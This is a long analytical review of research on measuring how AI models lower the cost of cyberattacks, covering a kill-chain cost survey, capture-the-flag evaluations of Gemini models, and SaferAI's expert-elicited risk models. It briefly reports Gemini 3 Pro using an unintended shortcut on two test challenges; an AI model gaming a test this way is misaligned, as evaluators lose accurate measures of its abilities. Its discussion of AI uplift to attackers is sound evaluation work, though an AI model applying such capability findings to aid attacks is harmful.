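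In *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs*, Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) combine the kill chain with Schneier's attack trees to measure what each stage costs the attacker. They began with ships' navigation systems, and wanted a way to judge risks when there are few records of real attacks. For each of the seven stages, the analyst lists the resources an attacker would need, such as skills, equipment, software or a password. The attacker needs everything on the list, but there may be several ways to get each item, just as there are several ways to open Schneier's safe.

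The analyst gives every option a cost range and a confidence value between 0 and 1, which reflects how much evidence supports the range. The analyst adds up the cheapest options to get the lowest plausible cost of the whole attack, and the most expensive ones to get the highest. Confidence in the total is calculated by averaging the options' confidence values for each resource and multiplying the averages. With seven resources at 0.8 each, it is only 0.21. Haga and colleagues think such a low value is natural, because each extra resource adds uncertainty, and they see the figure as useful mainly for comparing attacks.

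Their worked example is an attack on the electronic chart on a ship's bridge. Delivery is expensive because the chart system has no network connection, so the attacker has to get someone aboard. If the owner puts the system online to receive updates, much of that cost could disappear. One decision by the defender can therefore change which stage costs the most.

Eight security professionals tried an early version of the tool, and all thought that laying out the resources this way would make people more aware of the threat. This is evidence that the tool is useful for thinking about attacks, but not that its estimates are accurate. Haga and colleagues also concede that the method works best for one specific attack and less well when an attacker has many ways in.

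### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind later applied the cost approach to AI in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that defenders can't tell from test scores what to do. For example, if a model does well on a puzzle about taking software apart, a hospital still doesn't know whether to change anything. They see the main danger as a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for less skilled attackers, so they think evaluators should try to measure how far AI lowers those costs.

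The researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of cyberattacks as models improve. They compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that represents what people buy. The framework has four parts: choosing the basket, finding the bottlenecks, testing models on them, and scoring the change in cost.

To choose the basket, the researchers used a large set of incident records and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They gave priority to attacks that could do a lot of harm and that seemed likely, judging likelihood by how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries were using AI. They ended up with seven types:

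- **Phishing:** deceiving people with fake messages or websites.
- **Malware:** harmful software, including ransomware.
- **Denial of service:** overloading a website or network so that nobody else can use it.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** secretly intercepting traffic between two parties.
- **SQL injection:** getting a website to pass the attacker's commands to its database.
- **Cross-site scripting:** planting code in a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers.
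- **Zero-day attacks:** exploiting unknown flaws.

The 12,000 attempts are good evidence of what attackers try to do with AI, or at least of what Google noticed them trying. They are much weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because people may use AI for chores or for whatever it already does well, even if those tasks weren't slowing them down.

The types also overlap, since a phishing message may deliver malware, and some of them don't fit the kill chain well. An attacker who floods a website with traffic, for example, doesn't need to install anything on it. Haga and colleagues had already suggested that denial of service and social engineering might need a different set of stages.

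For the second part, Rodriguez and colleagues define a key bottleneck as a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. They consider factors including the time, labour and specialist knowledge required, and how hard it is to repeat the attack on a larger scale. They drew up a first list of candidates from the records of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that helps organisations recover from break-ins, then surveyed experts to check it. The third part tests the skills that the bottlenecks require.

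The fourth part is a "cost differential" score, meant to express how much a model would reduce the cost of each stage. The researchers never report this score as a number. The closest they come is a heat map shaded to show the possible cost reduction at each stage for six of the seven attack types (cross-site scripting has no row).

This is a big gap, because the score is supposed to connect test results to attackers' costs. A model that solves 30% of a set of puzzles doesn't necessarily cut the cost of the corresponding stage by 30%. It might save an attacker nothing if the unsolved 70% includes everything difficult, or save a lot if a person can quickly finish what the model starts. To fill in the score, researchers would need to know how long the same work takes with and without the model.

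### The expert survey

For their survey, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 attacks that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They excluded attacks from before 2010 so that the defences would be reasonably modern. Two of the attacks were on critical infrastructure, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Three were destructive or ransomware attacks, four were state espionage, and four were large data breaches at companies such as Equifax and Marriott.

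Ten offensive-security experts from Google then estimated what it would take to repeat the attacks, assuming the attacker was a cyber expert of median skill at Google working without AI. Each expert took two cases and received a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved at every stage. For each stage, the expert estimated ranges for the days of work and any direct spending, such as on hardware. Rodriguez and colleagues credit Haga and colleagues for the ranges and the division into stages. The experts also rated their confidence in their estimates. To avoid building the original attackers' mistakes into the results, they also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker might need.

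Seven of the cases had two estimators, who saw each other's reasoning and could revise their own figures. Six had one estimator, and a second expert gave anonymous feedback.

The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

| Stage | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
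|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |

Weaponization, the preparation of the harmful file or program, was the most common bottleneck and had the largest average share of resources. At about 250 working days a year, $206,700 is roughly five months of one expert's time. Weaponization and reconnaissance together make up 55% of the resources, so more than half of the estimated work comes before the attacker delivers anything to the target. The target's security team may see very little of that work, but if the attacker uses a commercial AI model for it, the model's developer might be better placed to notice.

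Weaponization still took less than 10% in four of the 13 cases. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in the data breaches than in the other kinds of attack.

### Reading the averages

It isn't clear which cases the averages cover. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the amounts as averages over the cases where a stage was a bottleneck, but this can't be true of the shares. Four of the shares are below 10%, which would be impossible if they came only from cases where the stage took at least 10%. The seven shares also add up to 100.46%, close to the 100% expected if each were an average over all 13 cases. The extra 0.46 is too large to come from rounding to two decimal places, so there may be a small error or a few missing estimates. The dollar figures might still be averages over the bottleneck cases only, in which case dividing one column by the other would be misleading.

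The SolarWinds attack has a large effect on the results. In that attack, which came to light in 2020, spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and so got into many organisations at once. Without this case, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500, which turns the most expensive stage in the table into one of the cheaper ones.

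If the shares are averages over all 13 cases, these figures imply that actions on objectives took about 97% of the resources for SolarWinds (13 × 17.6 − 12 × 11.0). This seems high for an attack known for its careful preparation. The experts may have counted much of the work inside the victims' networks under this stage, or the averages may cover a different set of cases. If they do cover all 13, leaving SolarWinds out would raise weaponization's average share to about 39% and reconnaissance's to about 21%, slightly strengthening the main finding.

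The 10% cut-off is also low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven stages, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. Across the 13 cases, the experts' estimates produced 34 bottlenecks, or between two and three per attack. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the cost of a stage that only just qualifies would make the attack only 10% cheaper. A stage's share of the cost is more informative than whether it counts as a bottleneck. For an attack with the average cost split, halving the cost of weaponization would save 18%, whereas eliminating the costs of installation and command and control would save less than 10%.

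The shares also depend on how the kill chain divides an attack into stages. Exploitation's share may be small because the stage covers the moment when the attacker's code runs, while most of the work of preparing that code can fall under weaponization. Dividing the attacks by the 14 ATT&CK tactics instead would have split the 17.60% for actions on objectives among several goals, and perhaps none of them would have reached the cut-off.

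### Where the model did best

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. They took the challenges from the unpublished collection of a security company, Pattern Labs, so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions in training. The model had 30 turns to solve each challenge and could run one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

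Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of 12, with six easy challenges and no hard ones. The researchers ran the model with two different sets of supporting software, which might explain the difference.

The model did best at operational security, or staying hidden and being hard to trace. The table lists its results for each skill beside the stages that seem closest to that skill. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves connect operational security mainly with installation and command and control, but the other matches are rougher.

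| Skill | Success rate | Closest stages | Share of resources in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | Installation, command and control | 10% |
| Malware development | 30% | Weaponization | 36% |
| Information gathering | 11% | Reconnaissance | 19% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | Exploitation, part of weaponization | 10%, plus some of weaponization's 36% |

So the model was strongest where the experts thought attackers spent the least. It was weakest at exploiting vulnerabilities, which includes developing the exploit, and some of that work probably belongs to the most expensive stage. The challenges also involved some delivery and actions on objectives, but the results for the four skills don't show how the model did on either.

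These percentages come from very few challenges. They match exactly if the model solved 6 of 15 challenges in operational security, 3 of 10 in malware development, 1 of 9 in information gathering and 1 of 16 in exploitation, for a total of 11 of 50. If so, solving one more exploitation challenge would have doubled the score for that skill. The gap between 40% and 6.25% is probably real, but the gap between 11% and 6.25% could easily be chance.

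The model often failed because it made simple mistakes in command syntax or got stuck trying small variations of an approach that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of exact commands. If so, the 40% may partly reflect the format of the puzzles, and the model might do worse at staying hidden from a real security team.

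*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a shorter account of the work, concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own. It also argued that other evaluations neglect evasion and persistence, where AI could be particularly effective.

These skills are worth testing mainly because staying hidden matters at almost every stage and affects whether the attack succeeds at all, which the cost shares don't measure. The survey doesn't justify testing them, since by the experts' estimates, help with installation and command and control would reduce an attacker's costs only slightly.

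### Later models on the same tests

The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are now mainly of historical interest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) uses the same 50 challenges as a "key skills" benchmark and concentrates on the 12 hard ones. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of those, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but the company's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly, and counted them.

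The rise from one to 11 somewhat overstates the improvement because the conditions changed. In the later tests, the agent could search the web and run scripts, and it had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. This scoring is more realistic for an attacker who can retry safely than for one who has to stay hidden.

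Google DeepMind had expected the original challenges to become too easy for models and had commissioned 13 harder ones from the same company. Each simulates a complete multi-stage attack, and together they cover all seven types in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from end to end. Its score on the original challenges reached Google DeepMind's "alert threshold", an early warning that a model may be approaching the level that matters, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached it.

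The two results show that a model's skill at separate tasks can far exceed its ability to carry out a whole attack. By late 2025, a Gemini model could do nearly all the hard tasks that Google had identified as bottlenecks, at least occasionally, but it still couldn't put an attack together.

The zero is less clearly reassuring if the concern is cost. Google DeepMind says its cyber tests aim to estimate how much a model would lower the average cost of a high-impact attack. A model could lower that cost a lot without completing an attack alone, because a skilled person could give it the slow parts and do the rest. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was already faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, though it still had trouble with harder ones. A score that counts only complete, unaided attacks would miss these savings.

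The company has a method that could capture them. Its experts estimated the cost of each stage in more than ten high-impact attacks, and the company then estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. It used the results to interpret the test scores but published no figures for the savings, so outsiders can't check how it got from scores of 11 out of 12 and zero out of 13 to a judgement about cost.

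Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro's but reaches the same conclusion. It doesn't give the number of challenges solved. In Deep Think mode, which uses more computation before answering, the model performed considerably worse once the company accounted for the cost of running it. A fair comparison between an agent and human labour has to include the computing cost of all the agent's failed attempts.

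### Whose costs, and which attacks?

All ten experts worked for one company, and for six of the 13 attacks the estimates came from a single person, even if a colleague commented on them. People with the same employer may share tools, training and ideas about what is difficult. Asking everyone to imagine the same median Google expert makes the estimates easier to compare, but few attackers resemble that person. If every day of work costs the same, the choice of salary doesn't affect each stage's share of the total cost, because halving the salary halves the cost of every stage.

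Differences in skill are a bigger problem. A beginner may never manage what takes an expert a month, and a share of total cost can't represent well a stage that someone is unable to do. Criminals can also buy existing tools and services, which could make weaponization cheap for them even if a Google expert would need five months to do it from scratch.

The survey may therefore be more useful for thinking about capable attackers who build their own tools than about the low-skilled attackers most company policies focus on.

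The experts also estimated the cost of the route the original attackers took. Haga and colleagues included several ways of obtaining each resource, so their model could show when an expensive option had a cheap substitute. The survey of past attacks doesn't include alternatives. If AI makes another route much cheaper, attackers may switch to it, and the costs of the old route will then no longer matter.

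The 36% for weaponization also shouldn't be taken as typical of cyberattacks in general, because Rodriguez and colleagues picked attacks for their exceptional impact, which they acknowledge is quite subjective to judge. The Stuxnet and SolarWinds attacks probably involved far more preparation than an ordinary ransomware attack on a small business. They are still reasonable cases for a company worried about severe harm to study.

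More importantly, the survey includes only attacks that succeeded. It leaves out attempts that a security team stopped early or that the attackers abandoned because they couldn't get any further. The survey might show how long successful attackers spent at each stage, but it is a poor guide to where other attacks fail.

The researchers' general definition of a bottleneck is mostly about failure, while the 10% rule is only about cost. Both will often pick out the same stages, since people tend to spend more time on difficult things. But if attackers spend months building a tool that almost always works and then depend on an employee opening one message, the message would account for very little of the cost in the survey, even if it failed four times out of five. Finding such stages requires success rates, which the researchers didn't ask the experts to estimate.

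## Estimating the change in risk from AI test scores

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to fill this gap with models of nine kinds of cyberattack, published in December 2025 by Murray and colleagues. They estimated how likely each part of an attack is to succeed without AI, and how much that likelihood changes if the attacker has an AI model that can solve certain test problems. They hoped to turn test scores into estimates of yearly damage, which would be more informative to a developer or regulator than the scores alone.

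The nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, target and method. The attacker levels come from RAND, a US research institute, and run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: one amateur | Small and medium-sized organisations | Deceive staff and redirect an invoice payment |
| Level 2: one to three people, about $10,000 | Organisations with sensitive data | Get in with bought passwords, steal data and demand money |
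| Level 2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Steal passwords and sell them to other criminals |
| Level 3: about ten professionals, up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flood a service with traffic |
| Level 3 | Small and medium-sized companies | Ransomware |
| Level 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| Level 4: leading cyber institutions | Mid-sized electricity company | Cut off power |
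| Level 4 | Major electricity company | Cut off power |
| Level 5: top state unit | Weapons manufacturer | Steal designs |

The researchers favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped any that seemed unrealistic or where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This makes a finding that AI helps in most of the nine attacks less surprising than it would be for a random sample.

For each scenario, they calculate:

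harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers measure all damage in dollars for simplicity, which suits ransomware better than espionage.

### Tactics instead of a network map

Murray and colleagues used the ATT&CK tactics instead of an attack tree for one typical company network. They decided against the tree because AI may help more in some networks than in others, there is little data about specific network setups, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. A scenario includes only the tactics that the attacker must succeed at for the attack to work, so the chance of success is the product of the tactics' conditional probabilities.

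The researchers split some tactics into techniques, ATT&CK's term for specific methods, and combine them using one of three rules. AND and OR work as they do in attack trees. CHOICE is like OR, except that the attacker can try only one of the techniques. The researchers don't split tactics that almost always succeed, because the extra detail would barely change the result.

Using a single probability for all uses of a tactic keeps the number of estimates manageable, but it loses much of the detail in an attack graph. For example, if an intruder has to move between machines ten times, the model can't show whether the first move or the tenth was the hard one.

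The model also treats every tactic as either a success or a failure. In the ransomware scenarios, the attacker has to both steal and encrypt the victim's data. Murray and colleagues mention that the criminal group Cl0p used to do both but now increasingly just steals the data. Their model would count an attack that only steals data as a failure, even if the victim paid.

### Steps that never fail

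In some scenarios, the researchers give reconnaissance and resource development a 100% chance of success. They reason that an attacker who finds no target or has no working tools never starts an attack, so the number of attempts already reflects these failures. They often leave out defense evasion because the chance of succeeding at each other tactic already accounts for the chance of getting caught during that tactic.

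This avoids counting the same failure twice, but it can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a criminal group begins 400 projects a year and half fail during preparation. An analyst could record 400 attempts with a 50% success rate at preparation, or 200 attempts with a 100% success rate. Both give the same number of successful attacks. If AI then makes preparation completely reliable, an analyst using the first method would see the preparation success rate double and could identify the bottleneck AI removed. With the second method, the analyst would see the number of attempts double but no change in any tactic's success rate, and so couldn't tell that preparation had been the bottleneck.

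The most affected stages, reconnaissance and weaponization, also took the most work in Google's expert survey, accounting for 55% of the resources. Murray and colleagues do expect AI to help with preparation, but they say this should appear as higher success rates in later tactics. For example, well-made malware is more likely to get past antivirus software when it runs. A large gain for execution in their results may therefore partly be a gain in preparation.

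### The first trial

To convert test scores into probabilities, the researchers ask experts to imagine an attacker with an AI model that can solve problems up to a certain difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues first tried this on a single step in March 2025, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked for the probability that a crime group, having already deceived its way into a large company, could create malware and get it working there. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

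In a two-hour online workshop, the experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They then discussed their estimates and could revise them.

The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But these figures come from only five people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding what was asked.

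The experts had worked in two separate groups, which reached opposite conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with the messy work of building real malware. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of the first group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the second gave 33%. One person in the first group had raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion. Someone assigned to the other group might well have lowered theirs instead.

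All of them had the same information about the tasks, so more test results of the same kind probably wouldn't have settled the disagreement. The researchers similarly wrote that building more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't help, and recommended tests closer to the real risk, such as uplift studies.

### Human and simulated experts

The December study used more experts and gave them more time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After an online discussion led by skilled forecasters, the experts made a second round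 of estimates.

Repeating this for the other scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values.

Besides Cybench, the researchers used BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They matched each factor with one of the two benchmarks. Some matches are reasonable, such as BountyBench for initial access, but others are very loose. For the chance that a victim pays the ransom, they used Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, though they admitted that neither benchmark was ideal.

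The researchers also had to describe a real model's score in terms the experts could use. The experts assume that an AI model solves every task up to some difficulty and nothing harder, but real models fail some easy tasks and solve some harder ones. The best system on BountyBench had found five of the flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added up these ranks and treated the total as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks. The real system had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones, so the experts were judging an AI model quite unlike the one that had taken the test.

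Finally, the researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results after 100,000 repetitions shows how uncertain the total is. Each calculation uses only one expert's values, so the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor are not mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

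### One ransomware attack, with and without AI

The report gives the most detail on the small-company ransomware scenario. The table shows the baseline and the simulated experts' most likely values. "2025 AI" means the best benchmark results the researchers had in October 2025, and "near-perfect AI" means a model that solves nearly all of both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | 2025 AI | Near-perfect AI |
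|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

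Four more tactics in the attack can fail: discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The researchers put the chance of success for each at 85% or 90% without AI. They didn't ask how AI would change these chances, because they only sought estimates for factors below 85%.

Multiplying the success probabilities of the nine tactics gives an attack a 6.4% chance of success without AI. An attack counts as successful once the attackers have stolen and encrypted the data, whether or not the victim pays. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times. At roughly $0.8 million each in ransom and recovery costs, the yearly harm is about $102 million.

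Repeating the multiplication with the 2025 AI values and the four other tactics unchanged gives about 10%. With near-perfect AI, the result is about 13%, double the baseline. No tactic improves by more than 17 percentage points, but the small gains compound. Execution contributes most to the increase with 2025 AI, and initial access contributes most with near-perfect AI.

Execution is the tactic most likely to fail in all three columns, so in that sense the bottleneck stays the same with AI. Its estimated chance of success falls from 61% to 60% as the AI improves, which makes no sense because the better model can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues found several such reversals in the simulated experts' answers.

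Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate. In the full sampling, the success rate with 2025 AI was most often around 1.6%, and 90% of the samples were between 0.4% and 15%. The 1.6% isn't directly comparable with the 6.4% baseline, which doesn't include the uncertainty in the factors. When several factors are very uncertain, their product tends to cluster at low values, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI makes attacks harder. For yearly harm with 2025 AI, 90% of the samples were between $9 million and $1.7 billion.

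The baseline is also shaky. The researchers arrived at ten criminal groups by starting with an assumed 700 partners of ransomware gangs and repeatedly narrowing them down by size, target and method. They calculated the number of attempts in different ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so the estimate of attempts depends partly on the success rate it is later multiplied by.

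### Bottlenecks outside the network

If success means getting paid, the weakest step is persuading the victim to pay, which is not one of the five tactics in the table. Only about 30% of victims pay, and the simulated experts thought that AI would hardly change this. They thought a victim's decision depends mainly on its finances, backups, insurance and company policy. The human experts disagreed more about this step than about most others. Some thought that AI could find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or write more persuasively in a foreign language.

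The bottleneck for a criminal may be persuading the victim to pay. This step matters much less for estimating the damage, because most of the cost is recovery, which the victim bears whether or not they pay.

The human experts also identified a barrier that no technical test would measure. An established ransomware gang must accept newcomers before they can work with it, and one gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts thought newcomers could manage without a gang, while others replied that victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the gang's name. If the second group is right, AI that makes hacking easier may not produce many more ransomware attackers.

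### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found higher expected harm with 2025 AI than without it. The estimates fell for espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead these attackers or get in their way, and several small reductions multiplied into a larger one. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. A range that loses a long upper tail has a lower average even if the best guess stays the same, so the method probably caused part of the decrease. The same problem may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

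Near-perfect AI generally raised the expected harm further. In the simulated experts' assessments of the attack on a major electricity company, for example, 2025 AI couldn't yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but a near-perfect model probably could. That would be a bottleneck in the usual sense, with little uplift until AI passes a certain level and much more afterwards.

The researchers divided the uplift among the factors to see where it came from. Because the factors multiply, they gave each one credit according to the logarithm of its increase, so a factor that doubles gets the same credit whether it started at 5% or 40%. None of the four main factors dominated. The success rate mattered most in some scenarios, and the number of attackers or the damage mattered most in others.

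The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. This is weak evidence that help with preparation isn't very important, although the number of attempts is one of the places where such help would be included in the model. The simulated experts' estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as attackers and attempts, were up to 70% lower. The finding about attempts therefore relies on the kind of estimate that the simulated experts seem worst at. Eight of the nine scenarios also had no human estimates of uplift to compare with.

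According to the report's summary, the tactics that gained the most were execution, impact and initial access. The detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios. For example, initial access was among the biggest contributors in many scenarios but had a negative effect in others.

The researchers sought estimates for exactly these five tactics in the small-company ransomware scenario. Tactics that already worked at least 85% of the time couldn't appear on the list because nobody estimated how AI would change them. Leaving them out is defensible, since raising a tactic's success rate from 85% to 100% increases the success rate of the whole attack by less than a fifth. But the list partly reflects which questions the researchers asked, and it gives little evidence of whether AI makes any of these steps faster.

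The researchers also examined whether AI would let attackers go after bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. They estimated that near-perfect AI would draw more attackers towards larger power companies, but that successful attacks would increase more against smaller ones.

### How much the estimates disagree

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other, especially about quantities, and disagreed more when the AI was more capable. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline figure.

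An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should arguably be less certain and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts held unusual views with great confidence.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems right for large differences within one scenario. The results don't seem to support ranking the five leading tactics against each other, because the order changes so much between scenarios.

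### Do the tests measure the right things?

The tests have aged quickly. The researchers wanted benchmarks that models at the time couldn't complete, and in October 2025 the best Cybench result they used was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are much stronger. In July 2026, BIS, the international organisation for central banks, described results on a different set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did even better a few weeks later. For models like these, the near-perfect column is probably a better guide than the 2025 one. Once a model solves all of Cybench, its score can't rise any further, so the SaferAI method can't account for additional gains in ability.

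Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (deceiving people), although several of the nine attacks depend on it. The largest uplift from 2025 AI was in the scenario where an amateur deceives staff into misdirecting a payment. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personal emails and gather information about the targets. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from general knowledge about AI and not from anything the benchmarks measured. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope to fill it.

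Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco raised a broader objection in 2025, arguing that cyber evaluations of language models don't capture real-world risk. Both took part in the March pilot, and Swanda also co-wrote the December report, which cites their paper. The report also says that isolated test scores leave out how abilities combine, how attackers behave and what the target is like, and it presents its models as a way to add these back.

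The models rely on expert judgement to turn test scores into estimates of risk, and the pilot showed that experts can read the same score quite differently. Uplift studies would avoid much of this problem. Murray and colleagues reply that such studies are expensive, can't realistically cover elite state hackers, and can only test existing AI, whereas their method can also consider future models. That is a fair reason to use estimates where there is no alternative. For less advanced attacks, though, researchers could run trials on some of the steps and compare the results with the experts' estimates.

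### Would it be better to ask for the total?

SaferAI also presented the method in a forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, where a commenter questioned whether dividing the attack into steps helps at all. The commenter suspected that experts would predict the total damage better if researchers simply described a new AI model to them and asked for an estimate. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as attackers making many more attempts if an attack is very profitable, or companies improving their defences as their losses grow.

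The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and may each imagine a different attack when asked a broad one. They cited older research in which dividing a question into parts produced better estimates, but conceded that it might not apply here. They also agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. The models treat the factors as independent, leave out defenders' responses, and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards.

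The commenter was unconvinced that agreement on narrow questions is an advantage. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a formula chosen by the researchers hides that disagreement. This is a good argument against trusting the totals, but it matters less for finding bottlenecks, because an expert who gives only a total hasn't said which step AI would make easier. Researchers could ask for that separately, as the authors note, but a written-out model makes it easier to see where two experts differ.

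*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, describes this method as one of two current approaches to modelling AI-enabled risks. The other uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain events affect one another, to help decide how much risk is too much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cyberattacks. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ more in purpose than in mathematics.

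In replies on the forum, the SaferAI team says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their current approach. They are working on adding other evidence, including results from cyber ranges, records of what AI models did during tests, and reports of real incidents. They would also like to ask experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total, and use the estimates of the total to find where their division of an attack into steps is unrealistic.

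## Designing tests that show where an agent gets stuck

SaferAI's models depend on experts' guesses about how skill at one step affects a whole attack. Evaluators can observe some of this directly when an agent works alone in a simulated network. Such a test can show what stops the agent, but not where a human attacker would get stuck. Published tests use four main designs, some of which rely on milestones, which are checkpoints that mark an agent's progress.

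| Design | What evaluators learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Test one stage alone | How well the agent does that stage from a good starting position | Whether the stage affects the outcome of an attack |
| Score milestones during a full run | How far the agent gets | Why it stopped, and how it would do at stages it never reached |
| Start the agent at a later point | How it does at stages it rarely reaches | Whether it would do as well after its own earlier work |
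| Give help at one stage of a full run | Whether the help changes the final result | Whether smaller, more realistic help would do the same |

Giving the agent help at a stage is the only design that directly tests whether that stage is a bottleneck. A bottleneck limits the whole attack, so relieving it has to change the final result. With the other designs, evaluators measure how the agent performs and then have to make assumptions about how the stages combine.

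### Testing a stage alone

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided penetration testing, which uses authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences, into six stages. Fixed tools did the first stage, collecting information about the target, and nine language models attempted the other five on 12 simulated web targets. The models started each stage from the experts' correct answer to the previous one, so a mistake in one stage couldn't affect the results of later ones.

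| Stage | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' priorities |
| Writing an exploit | 0.26 | Share of exploits that worked |
| Fixing a faulty exploit | 0.60 | Share that then ran without syntax errors |

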